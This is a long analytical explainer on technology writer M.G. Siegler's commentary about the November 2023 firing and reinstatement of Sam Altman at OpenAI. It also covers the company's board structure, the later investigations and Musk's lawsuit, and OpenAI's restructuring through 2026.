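# M.G. Siegler on the November 2023 OpenAI Board Crisis

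## The five days at OpenAI, and who M.G. Siegler is

M.G. Siegler is an American technology writer and investor who publishes Spyglass, a website of technology commentary. He is a former reporter who spent more than a decade funding start-ups. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had fired him lost their seats. Some people in the industry, including Siegler, now call those days "the Blip", and he has written about them repeatedly since.

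### From blogger to investor

Siegler began as a web developer in 2005 and moved into journalism, first at the technology news site VentureBeat and from 2009 at its larger rival TechCrunch. In October 2011, aged 29, he agreed to join his former TechCrunch boss Michael Arrington at a new venture capital fund, CrunchFund, as Primack reported in *Q&A with MG Siegler* (2011). CrunchFund was small, with a $20 million first fund and three founders (Arrington, Siegler and Patrick Gallagher), according to PE Hub's *Google Ventures Hires MG Siegler Away from Arrington's CrunchFund*.

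Nineteen months later Siegler moved again, to Google Ventures, now called GV, as a general partner, one of the people who choose the firm's investments. Gruber (2013), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, quoted the announcement and added, "Did not see this one coming." At GV Siegler mostly backed young consumer companies. GV's biography of him, *M.G. Siegler*, lists Slack, Stripe and the podcasting company Anchor, which Spotify bought, among his investments, but does not list OpenAI.

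Siegler was still at GV when OpenAI's board fired Altman, and he left in June 2024. His exact position that November is less certain. *M.g. Siegler*, a people-search listing and a weak source, shows him as general partner until 2023 and then as venture partner, usually a looser, part-time role, until 2024. It doesn't give the month he changed roles.

Siegler's employer matters because GV belongs to Alphabet, the parent of Google, which competes directly with OpenAI. Sraders (2023), in *GV promotes 4 new general partners*, described GV as Alphabet's "independent" venture firm, with $8 billion, but Alphabet still owns it even if GV picks its own investments. During the crisis, and for the first five months of Spyglass, Siegler therefore worked for a company whose owner stood to gain from trouble at OpenAI. His trade could also have biased him the other way, because OpenAI's outside backers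 included well-known venture firms such as Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz, and a fellow venture investor might sympathise with backers who had no say. Neither interest shows that any particular post is slanted, but readers should know about both.

### Spyglass and the outlets before it

Spyglass opened on 22 January 2024, two months after Altman's return. The launch post, *In From the Cold* (Siegler, 2024), describes it as "a link blog, a column, and a newsletter". The link blog consists of short posts that link to articles elsewhere and comment on them. The column carries longer analysis, some of it for paying members, and the newsletter rounds up what Siegler has been reading and writing.

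Before Spyglass, Siegler wrote in several places. The oldest was 500ish, a Medium publication he had kept up sporadically for over a decade. In *3 Great Products*, posted the day after Spyglass launched, he explained that the name referred to a target of about 500 words, which he often missed. He also had 5ish, a Substack newsletter built around five or so links, and a personal blog on Medium. He was still using 500ish at the end of 2023, when he announced Spyglass there some weeks before it opened.

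So anything Siegler wrote while Altman was out of a job appeared in those older outlets or on social media. The Spyglass archive starts later, when Siegler already knew that Altman had won. That affects how much credit his interpretation deserves, because it is much easier to explain why a board was bound to lose once it has lost.

Siegler promised readers an insider's knowledge. He named as one model Matt Levine, a former Goldman Sachs banker whose Bloomberg newsletter draws on that experience. After a dozen years in venture capital, Siegler wrote, he would "like to think I know some stuff", and he complained that much of what he read about the industry was uninformed or misinformed. He described his change of job as becoming "a writer who invests, rather than an investor who writes". In a footnote to the same post, he conceded that people with the best information have little reason to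 share it, and often good reason not to, while the people keen to share usually have much less of it. He added that there were things he still could not talk about himself.

Siegler knows start-ups, founders and investors in general, but nothing in his published career gave him inside knowledge of OpenAI's board. Almost any commentator that week would have had the same limitation.

Siegler also wrote that his guiding aim was simply to be right. He promised to revisit his mistakes and told readers to hold him to it. Readers can do that with his writing on OpenAI, because much more evidence about the firing has since come out.

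### Why the board could fire Altman

Four people removed the head of a company that investors valued at around $80 billion. A 2019 legal arrangement gave them the power to do so.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a research charity, OpenAI, Inc. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff. To raise money from investors without giving them control, they set up a company under the charity that OpenAI (2019) called "capped-profit". Investors and employees could profit up to a limit agreed in advance. For the first investors, the limit was 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. Anything above that would go to the charity.

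The charity's board still governed the company, and the company's first legal duty was to OpenAI's charter, a published statement of its mission. That mission was to make sure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits everyone. Every investor and employee with a stake signed an agreement that the charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only a minority of directors could hold such stakes, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

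In November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI:

- Sam Altman, the chief executive
- Greg Brockman, the president, who chaired the board
- Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist

The other three came from outside:

- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur
- Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

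The board had shrunk to six members after Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd resigned earlier in the year and nobody replaced them. The charity's bylaws allowed a majority of directors, which was now four, to remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting.

Altman co-founded OpenAI but owned no shares he could use to fight his firing. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Board Forces Out Sam Altman, for Cause* (2023), published the day he was fired, contrasted OpenAI with Meta, which cannot fire Mark Zuckerberg. Founders like Zuckerberg control their companies' votes.

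The investors had no formal way to step in either. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board, as Confino explained in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (2023). Unlike shareholders in an ordinary company, OpenAI's investors could not vote out the directors.

Microsoft had no vote, but it did have practical power because it supplied computing that OpenAI needed to train and run its models. Albergotti (2023), in *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft's $10 billion investment*, reported that Microsoft had so far wired only a small part of the money. The funding came in instalments, and a significant portion was cloud computing instead of cash.

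In October 2025 OpenAI turned the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to pursue a stated mission, and removed the caps. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's directors. It held 26% of the company's shares at the changeover, and Microsoft held roughly 27%.

### 17 to 22 November 2023

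Altman learned of his dismissal on a video call around midday, California time, on Friday 17 November. Soon afterwards, OpenAI (2023) announced that the board had concluded, after a "deliberative review process", that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered its work. The statement gave no example. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, learned of the dismissal one minute before the public did, according to an Axios report cited by Confino.

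In the same statement, the board named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and said Brockman would step down as chairman but keep his job, reporting to the new chief executive. Brockman quit that day instead. He wrote on X that he had not known in advance about the meeting to fire Altman, which is strange because the chairman normally calls board meetings. Three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor, also resigned.

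Talks about bringing Altman back began over the weekend. On Sunday 19 November Altman posted a photograph of himself with an OpenAI visitor's pass, captioned "first and last time i ever wear one of these" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). Murati, the board's choice as interim chief, was pushing to rehire both Altman and Brockman. The board instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, who became the third person to run OpenAI in three days.

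Nadella responded almost immediately by announcing that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft, and on Monday he extended the offer to anyone at OpenAI who wanted to leave. If Nadella kept his promise, employees who quit over Altman would no longer have to look for jobs, and could work with the same colleagues and boss at a much richer company.

The employee letter appeared on Monday 20 November, and Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* printed it in full. The signatories wrote that the board had never produced written evidence for its allegations, despite many requests, and that the company's leadership team had come to believe the board was negotiating in bad faith. They also objected that the board had replaced Murati within two days of appointing her. According to the signatories, the directors had told senior managers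 that letting OpenAI collapse "would be consistent with the mission."

Those words come from a document the board's opponents wrote to force it out, so they are not a neutral record. The remark is not absurd as a description of the legal structure, because the directors' duty was to the charter and every employee with a stake had signed papers putting the charter ahead of that stake. But it was a disastrous thing to tell people whose work and savings were tied up in the company.

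The signatories demanded that all the current directors resign after appointing two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and that Altman and Brockman get their jobs back. Taylor was a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Hurd was a former congressman who had left OpenAI's board earlier that year. The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, but two sentences later they wrote that they would do so "imminently" unless the board met their demands.

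Press reports disagree about how many people signed, mostly because the number kept climbing during the day. Neowin reported nearly 500. Confino, writing that night, reported more than 700 of roughly 750 staff. *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (The Irish Times, 2023) gives the most complete count, 747 of 770 staff by the end of Monday, or 97%. Murati and Sutskever both signed.

Sutskever's signature was surprising because he had voted to fire Altman three days earlier and was now demanding, among other things, his own resignation. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," he wrote on X that morning, in a post that Hetzner and Ivanova quoted in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (2023). He added that he had never meant to harm OpenAI and would do all he could to reunite it. That left D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner opposed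 to nearly the whole workforce.

Nadella was ready to employ Altman. He also said Microsoft would keep working with OpenAI but wanted changes in how its board operated. "Surprises are bad," he told Bloomberg. He did not make clear whether Microsoft would ask for board seats, as Jones noted in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes* (2023).

The three directors held out through Monday, and negotiations continued on Tuesday. Early on Wednesday 22 November, OpenAI announced an "agreement in principle", which Fortune (2023) reproduced. Altman would return as chief executive under a new initial board made up of Bret Taylor (chair), former US Treasury Secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo.

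The staff got most of what they had asked for. Altman and Brockman returned to the company. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and one of the two people the staff had suggested for it became its chair. But D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman, kept his seat, and neither Altman nor Brockman regained theirs.

Altman formally resumed the job at the end of the month. In messages to staff that OpenAI published, he wrote that the company had lost no employees, and Taylor announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board. Taylor also promised an independent review of what had happened, and in December he and Summers chose the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out. The directors who had fired Altman had still not publicly given an example of the lack of candour they had accused him of.

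## Siegler's comments from the firing to the end of 2024

Nothing Siegler wrote about OpenAI during the five days of the crisis, or in the two months between the crisis and the launch of Spyglass, has been found. His earliest datable comment on it is from early March 2024, more than three months after Altman got his job back. He may have published little that autumn. When Spyglass turned one in January 2025, he wrote in *One Year Undercover* that he had his confidence back "after years away from the day-to-day activity".

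Siegler held at least one opinion at the time, if his memory is right. In *Nothing Boring About OpenAI's Board*, a post of 10 July 2024, he recalled that "before this site even existed" he had found it odd that Microsoft would want a formal role at OpenAI, given how closely regulators were already watching its investment. OpenAI announced Microsoft's non-voting observer at the end of November 2023, so he presumably formed that view in the eight weeks or so before Spyglass opened. His view of Microsoft's role doesn't show whether he expected Altman to win.

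### Musk's lawsuit and the new board

Siegler made the March comment in response to a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and later fallen out with it. Musk accused the company and Altman of putting profit ahead of the public good. At that point the public knew the old board's one-line accusation against Altman and the names of the three people on the new board, and WilmerHale was still working on its review.

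In *It Depends What the Meaning of the Acronym 'AGI' Is*, Siegler thought Musk's suit read like sour grapes but took its central argument seriously. Microsoft's licence covered only technology short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and OpenAI's nonprofit board decided when the company had reached it. Musk claimed that GPT-4, released in 2023, was already AGI, so Microsoft had no right to it. He also claimed that the new board would never admit this. His complaint called the directors "captured, conflicted and compliant" and pointed to Microsoft's observer, whose employer stood to lose a fortune if the board declared that AGI had arrived.

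Siegler wrote, "It's not the worst argument!" He thought OpenAI and Microsoft both had too much money at stake to judge the question fairly, and that Musk had conflicts of his own, so a jury might have to define AGI. He thought this could make the case the most important in Silicon Valley for quite some time.

The charge of conflict of interest is stronger than the charge of capture. Any OpenAI board would hurt the company's income by declaring AGI, including the board that fired Altman. Microsoft had no vote on the new board, and one of its three members, D'Angelo, had voted for the firing. But unlike the board that fired Altman, the new directors had seen their predecessors cross him and lose their seats within days, which could make a board timid even if no one had captured it.

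Siegler ended with a joke about who could bring such a case. A law professor, Brian Quinn, had told *The New York Times* that Musk made a compelling argument but probably had no right to sue, because only a nonprofit's dues-paying members, its directors or state regulators could do so. "If only there were some former, pissed-off ex-directors of OpenAI out there", Siegler wrote. Quinn had mentioned only directors, though, so former directors might not have been able to sue either. Musk withdrew the suit in June, the day before a judge was due to rule on whether to dismiss it.

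WilmerHale finished its review on 8 March. OpenAI said the firm had interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the published summary, as reported in Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024), the old directors had "broad discretion" to fire Altman, but "his conduct did not mandate removal". They fired him because of a "loss of trust" between themselves and management, without giving him a chance to answer their concerns or realising that his removal would destabilise the company.

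"Did not mandate" is a weak form of clearance, because very little short of fraud would force a board to dismiss a chief executive. Most dismissals are matters of judgement, and the review accepted that the old board was entitled to exercise its own. The review's clients, Taylor and Summers, also owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back. They declared full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and Altman rejoined the board along with three new directors. These were Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery-delivery company Instacart. Paul Nakasone, a former National Security Agency official, joined later, as Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024) noted.

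Siegler's main posts on OpenAI that May and July don't mention the review or name any of these directors. But the additions are relevant to the charge he had called "not the worst argument". Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who follows OpenAI closely, assessed them that month in *OpenAI The Board Expands*. He judged that Altman was firmly back in control of the company, but he saw no strong known ties between Altman and the new directors, and thought it far from obvious that Altman would control them in another crisis.

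Mowshowitz worried that, as far as he could tell, none of the three new board members had a technical understanding of AI or any known opinions about its dangers. Musk's complaint, with which Siegler half agreed, was about whether the board would want to recognise AGI. If Mowshowitz was right, some members might not have been able to recognise it.

### Toner's account and Microsoft's rescue

In the last week of May 2024, Helen Toner publicly gave the kind of specific, checkable example that the board had withheld in November. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, reported an interview in which she said of the board, "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". That would mean the directors supervising Altman found out about his company's best-known product in the same way as everyone else. She was giving one side's account, but it fits the loss of trust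 that WilmerHale described.

That same week, Siegler published his first long piece on Microsoft and OpenAI, *Will OpenAI Bite the Microsoft Hand That Feeds?*, on Spyglass. It opens with the week's headlines about OpenAI, including that its current and former directors were arguing in opinion pieces in *The Economist*. Siegler didn't say which side he believed or discuss Toner's example.

That gap matters because the piece goes on to retell the crisis. Siegler begins where things went wrong "leading to the ouster", but he gives no reason for the board's decision and doesn't name Sutskever. The closest he comes is a remark that OpenAI had set up a new safety committee after the people previously responsible for keeping its AI aligned left. Sutskever, who had left that month, was one of them.

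Siegler wrote that Microsoft was "the key partner who stepped in to put Altman back in place" and that Nadella had "seemingly moved heaven and Earth" to do it. He also thought the episode had exposed a danger for Microsoft, which had invested billions in "what was still structured as a non-profit company".

Altman's words partly support the first claim. Nadella (2023), in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, reproduced Altman's message from the night of the settlement, in which Altman said he was looking forward to returning "with the new board and w satya's support". A week later Altman thanked Microsoft's leaders for being "ready to welcome all of us if we couldn't achieve our primary goal". That goal was evidently to get OpenAI back, with the jobs at Microsoft as the fallback.

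But Microsoft's offer gave Altman's side leverage over the directors only because almost the entire staff had signed a letter threatening to accept it. When Siegler recounts the rescue in his posts from May to August, he leaves out the letter and so gives Nadella credit that belongs partly to the people who signed it. The staff needed Microsoft too, since it is much easier to threaten to resign with a job waiting. Siegler came close to acknowledging the staff's role in July, when he referred in passing to Microsoft's "near-hiring of Sam Altman and the rest of OpenAI".

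His second claim holds up better. Ben Thompson had taken nearly the opposite view in the middle of the crisis. In *OpenAI's Misalignment and Microsoft's Gain*, published in his business newsletter Stratechery on 20 November 2023, he called events "a phenomenal outcome for Microsoft". Nadella had just announced that Altman and Brockman were joining Microsoft. The company already had a perpetual licence to OpenAI's existing technology, and it would have gained the researchers too if they had followed Altman.

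They didn't, because Altman went back to OpenAI two days later. Microsoft still had a very large stake in a company that a charity controlled, but everyone now knew the charity's directors might act without telling Microsoft. Thompson's judgement was reasonable on the Monday he made it. Siegler, writing six months later, was describing what had actually happened.

He argued that Microsoft's later behaviour showed it had noticed the danger. In March 2024 Microsoft had hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, to run its consumer AI. It also hired most of the roughly 70 staff of his start-up, Inflection AI, and agreed to pay Inflection $650 million, but did not buy the company. Siegler, who liked to call this "totally not" an acquisition, read it as a hedge against OpenAI. In July he traced the method of hiring a start-up's people without buying the company to the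 weekend when Microsoft nearly did the same with OpenAI. That is plausible, but the only support he gave was that the two cases were similar and that the OpenAI weekend came first.

Better evidence for the hedge came in October, when The New York Times published *Microsoft and OpenAI's Close Partnership Shows Signs of Fraying*. Citing four anonymous people familiar with the talks, the newspaper reported that Altman had asked Nadella for billions more in the autumn of 2023. Nadella was at first willing, but he and Microsoft reconsidered after the board fired Altman.

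Siegler acknowledged that Microsoft had another reason to seek other partnerships. In *Microsoft's Hedge Against OpenAI*, an August post about a *Financial Times* report, he highlighted a comment by an unnamed Microsoft sales executive, who said these partnerships were a safeguard in case OpenAI went down, but also in case a new start-up built something better. The second reason would have applied even if the board had never fired Altman. In the same report, Eric Boyd, the Microsoft vice-president who managed the relationship, said that "at least to me" there had been no particular change of strategy. Siegler called this "a great equivocation". He was probably right that the answer was guarded, but Boyd did not admit that the strategy had changed.

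### Who gets to be in the room

In early July 2024, Bloomberg reported that Phil Schiller, Apple's former marketing chief, would join OpenAI's board as an observer for Apple, which had just agreed to build ChatGPT into its devices. Siegler, who had been both a director and an observer at several companies, explained in *Apple Set to be in the Room Where OpenAI Happens* that observers cannot vote but sit through every board meeting, "Listening. Weighing in." They may have to step out when the board discusses something that competes with their employer, but they still learn a lot.

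He found it striking that Apple would get this for nothing when it had cost Microsoft "$15B or so". In May, he had put Microsoft's investment at $13 billion. Microsoft got its access only after OpenAI "nearly imploded" and Nadella stepped in. Siegler guessed that Microsoft had stayed out of the boardroom earlier to avoid looking as if it controlled OpenAI, and that after November it wanted more oversight, "and understandably so!"

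About eight days later, Apple was no longer going to take its observer seat, and Microsoft was giving up its own. In the letter that Axios reported, Microsoft said it was confident in OpenAI's direction and no longer thought its "limited role as an observer" was necessary. OpenAI said it would instead hold regular meetings with its partners and investors.

Siegler didn't believe the official version. He thought Microsoft had probably traded its own seat for a promise to keep Apple out, and that it also wanted to calm regulators. Both moves became public on the same day, and competition authorities were looking at the partnership, but neither fact shows that there was a trade. A month later, he called the idea that Microsoft had blocked Apple "pure speculation".

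He was more confident about Microsoft's phrase "limited role", which he dismissed as silly semantics: "if you're in the room, you're in the room." Directors, he added, mostly vote on things like stock grants and the minutes of the last meeting. This is a useful description of an ordinary start-up board, and few reporters could have given it first-hand. It fits OpenAI's board in November 2023 less well, because the directors' vote decided whether Altman stayed, and they could cast it in writing, without a meeting to observe. An observer from Microsoft might have noticed the bad feeling between Altman and the directors over the preceding months, but it is hard to see how one could have learned of the firing in advance, let alone stopped it.

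Siegler also came closest to a verdict on the new board in the July post. He allowed that after the near-collapse there was a case for putting "an adult in the room", and wrote that Microsoft could have done this, "and actually did do" it, without sending one of its own people. He seems to have meant the new directors, and to have thought that Microsoft helped choose them, though he gave no evidence that it did. The staff have at least as good a claim to have influenced the choice, since the employee letter had publicly asked for Bret Taylor by name two days before he became chairman.

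### Whether a charity could run OpenAI

By August 2024, Siegler was writing about OpenAI's non-profit structure. Three senior people had just left or gone on leave, and he went back to the 2015 blog post that announced OpenAI. The post promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the subtitle of *OpenAI Generates More Turmoil*, Siegler concluded, "It's probably time to change that non-profit structure for good".

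His evidence included a count of how many of the eleven people named in the 2015 announcement were still at OpenAI, which he repeated a few days later in his post on Microsoft's hedge. Five had left in 2017 or 2018, though he noted that Musk's departure was different. Of the other six, including one who left and came back, four had gone within the past few months, leaving two still at work. Siegler thought they had left because they signed up for a mission opposed to having anything to do with business, and OpenAI had since become a business. Most companies change as they grow, he wrote, but most don't begin "by planting such idealistic and stringent flags in the ground", and in OpenAI's case this had "come back to bite them."

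The numbers are accurate, but the explanation is imprecise. The first five left before OpenAI created its capped-profit company in 2019, so they can't have been reacting to it. Siegler suggested that those early years were hard because the group wanted nothing to do with business. He therefore blamed the early departures on too little commerce, which is the opposite of how he explained the later ones. His four recent departures also included Brockman, who was on sabbatical. Brockman had resigned in protest when the board fired Altman, so he is an odd example of a founder driven away by the company Altman was building.

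In September Siegler cited OpenAI's hiring as another sign that it was "a very different company, period." It had more than 1,700 employees, and 80% of them, or 1,360 people by his calculation, had started after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

If 1,360 of the 1,700 employees had joined since ChatGPT, about 340 had been there before it, and nearly all of those must have been among the 770 staff of November 2023. So at least four in ten of the staff during the crisis had joined the older, smaller OpenAI. Since 97% of all staff signed the letter, the support that saved Altman can't have come only from newcomers who had joined a successful product company and cared little for the charity.

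Siegler's doubts about the charity also rested on his doubts about AGI. OpenAI's founders wanted unusual controls because they expected to build something too powerful for an ordinary company to own. In his May piece, Siegler reported hearing more and more that AGI "might be nowhere near reality", and he thought OpenAI could become one of the most important companies in the world without it. If so, the charity would be guarding against a distant or imaginary danger while making it harder to raise money. Such doubts about AGI were common enough in the spring of 2024 but have become much harder to hold since.

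OpenAI's relations with Microsoft kept getting worse. In October, Siegler's *The War of the AI Roses* compared the two companies to the couple in the 1989 film *The War of the Roses*, who sabotage each other because neither will move out of the house. OpenAI's need for money was also becoming urgent. Another of his October posts, listed in Spyglass' *Microsoft & OpenAI*, estimated from the company's projections that it might need another $25 billion.

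At the end of December, OpenAI set out its plan to become a for-profit company. In *Being for the Benefit of OpenAI*, Siegler called the change "messy, complicated, conflicted, and yet necessary". He wrote that the company had made it clear that "it's for-profit or bust, perhaps quite literally".

This is a strong argument about money. Investors who had watched four directors nearly empty the company over a weekend had good reason to want a different arrangement before they put in billions more. The crisis is weaker evidence that a charity cannot govern such a company. The old board's legal powers worked as written, and Altman was out within the hour. The directors failed because they gave no convincing reason for firing him and had not foreseen how the staff and Microsoft would respond. A conventional board that sacked a popular chief executive this way would have faced the same staff letter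 and rival job offer.

Siegler's position is also in tension with what he wrote in March, when he agreed that OpenAI and Microsoft had too much of a conflict of interest to be trusted to decide whether AGI had arrived. The charity's board was at least supposed to put the mission ahead of the investors in making that decision. Making OpenAI more attractive to investors would not remove the conflict.

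## Siegler's comments as testimony and documents emerged, 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2024, outsiders had still not seen the directors' evidence against Altman. A newspaper investigation and a lawsuit revealed much of it over the next eighteen months.

### What the directors had against Altman

On 28 March 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* published an account by its reporter Keach Hagey, taken from a forthcoming book about OpenAI. Hagey's sources were insiders who did not speak under oath.

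Several of the complaints concerned safety checks. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's account, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and Altman hadn't told the board. The directors were also surprised to learn that he personally owned OpenAI's $175 million start-up fund. Altman said he did not benefit from it.

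In *OpenAI #12*, Mowshowitz reviewed Hagey's account and thought a different episode was the most serious. Altman had told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board because of an article Toner had written, but McCauley had said no such thing. Mowshowitz thought this was enough to justify the firing, because Altman had misled one director about another to get rid of a third.

Hagey also said the board kept quiet in November 2023 largely to protect Murati, who had supplied much of its information. But the directors didn't explain themselves to Murati either, even as they asked her to take over as interim chief executive. Mowshowitz pointed out that protecting her was no reason to withhold an explanation from her.

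Sutskever gave his version under oath on 1 October 2025, in a pretrial deposition for the suit Musk had brought in 2024 after dropping his first one. He confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo for the three outside directors, at their request. On the first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and pitting them against one another. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away.

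Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati, and Sutskever hadn't checked her stories with the other people involved. In one, Altman had allegedly told Murati that OpenAI's legal department saw no need for the safety committee to review GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever never asked Jason Kwon, the lawyer concerned, about this. According to Hagey, Kwon denied having said it. Sutskever testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

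The memo is weaker evidence than its length suggests, because much of it is one executive's complaints, collected by another. But Sutskever had little to gain by standing by it. He still owned a stake in OpenAI that he later valued at about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), and he believed OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers.

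The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Musk again accused OpenAI of putting profit first, and his lawyers used the firing to attack Altman's honesty. In recorded testimony played for jurors on 6 May, Murati said that Altman told different people opposite things and was "creating chaos", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Shivon Zilis, who had left the board earlier in 2023, testified that the directors "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without telling them. That supports Toner's claim that they learned of it on Twitter. But Zilis was not a neutral witness, because she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him.

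Toner testified by video that there was "no one single cause" for the firing. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that the directors had seen a pattern in Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to their oversight. Altman denied this when he took the stand on 12 May, saying "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He attributed the trouble to "misunderstandings" and criticised how the directors had removed him.

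On 18 May, after two hours, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never had to choose between these accounts. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune (2026) noted that the jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure. They also did not have to define AGI, which Siegler had thought a jury might have to do when he wrote about Musk's first suit.

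### The case for bringing Altman back

Two of the most damaging witnesses against Altman had helped bring him back. Murati testified that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She said OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever said he signed the employee letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

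Murati returned to the subject on 4 June 2026, in an interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang, *Thinking Machines’ Murati on AI’s Next Chapter* (2026). She stood by the feedback she had given the board. But she said that there had been no transition plan, and that she felt she had to act when she saw the decision might be catastrophic. When Chang asked what would have happened if she hadn't, Murati answered, "I think quite likely OpenAI would have imploded." She was defending her own part in the crisis, mainly her push for Altman's return, so she had a reason to think the danger was great.

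This argument is about OpenAI's survival and does not refute the directors' complaints. Altman may have misled the board, and OpenAI may still have been unable to survive losing him that way. The underlying dispute between the two sides is over who put the company in danger.

Mowshowitz thought OpenAI could easily have carried on under someone else if Altman had not been willing to destroy it to get back in. Toner put much of the responsibility on Murati. In testimony that Chang read out, Toner said Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow without realising "she was the wind". By Hagey's account, Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the firing, resign, or watch the executive team quit. If Murati had defended the decision instead, the staff might have accepted it, but it is hard to see how she could have when the directors wouldn't tell her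 what it was based on.

Sutskever's deposition is also awkward for the directors. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. Yet he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. He also confirmed that Toner had told executives that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission, and he remembered her putting it even more directly. The main source for that remark had previously been the employee letter.

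He also described an alternative to Altman's return. Over the weekend, the directors held a call with the leaders of Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed the merger and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive. The Marketing AI Institute reported that Toner publicly denied this and also denied having set up the call. The talks ended quickly. Even if Toner is right, the board was considering handing OpenAI to a competitor within days of firing its chief executive, which suggests it had no settled plan for running the company without him.

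### Siegler on the charity's control

Siegler has no known post about Hagey's account or the deposition. In 2025 he wrote mainly about OpenAI's attempt to change its legal structure and mentioned the firing as part of that story.

In early May 2025 OpenAI dropped the part of its December plan that would have taken control away from the nonprofit. Siegler noted in *Not a Normal Company* that the nonprofit would stay in charge and the business would become a public benefit corporation. In September the board's chairman also promised the nonprofit a stake worth more than $100 billion (Taylor, 2025, *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*).

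The attorneys general of California and Delaware could block the conversion, and in *OpenAI & Microsoft Agree to Agree, Tentatively* Siegler called OpenAI's announcement of the figure "clearly PR meant to sway those states". He accepted that the charity would probably be the richest nonprofit ever.

The restructuring on 28 October 2025 turned the investors' capped rights to future profits into ordinary shares. The charity received a 26% stake and a warrant, which gave it a right to more shares if OpenAI's valuation reached a certain level. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* pointed out that OpenAI did not publish how many shares the warrant covered.

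Siegler wrote that day in *OpenAI Gets Their Cake and Microsoft Gets Their Stake* that OpenAI was converting into a for-profit, "Well, sort of", because it was "still actually controlled by a non-profit". He thought the structure wasn't exactly what OpenAI wanted, but that the states and Microsoft would approve it. So he took the non-profit's legal control to be real, and saw it mostly as a condition OpenAI had to meet to complete the deal.

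Siegler did not ask whether the charity's directors would ever dare to use that control. Mowshowitz had asked this in the spring, after reading Hagey. Though unsure a year earlier, Mowshowitz now wrote that Altman effectively controlled OpenAI and that his assurances that the board could fire him meant very little in practice. The restructuring can't settle the question, because the 2023 board also had full legal power over Altman and still lost its fight with him.

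The outcome counts against Siegler's view at the end of 2024 that OpenAI faced a choice of "for-profit or bust", because the company got its money without removing the charity. By May 2026 it was valued at $852 billion, according to Ortutay and O'Brien. Investors evidently cared more about owning uncapped shares than about who appointed the directors, or they assumed the directors would not try to remove Altman again. Siegler was right that the old terms had to change, and in October he stressed that there was now "actual equity for sale".

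His guesses about the ownership stakes were also close. About a year earlier he had guessed that Microsoft would end up with 33% and the charity with 25%. Microsoft disclosed that it held about 27%, and that it would have held 32.5% without recent funding rounds.

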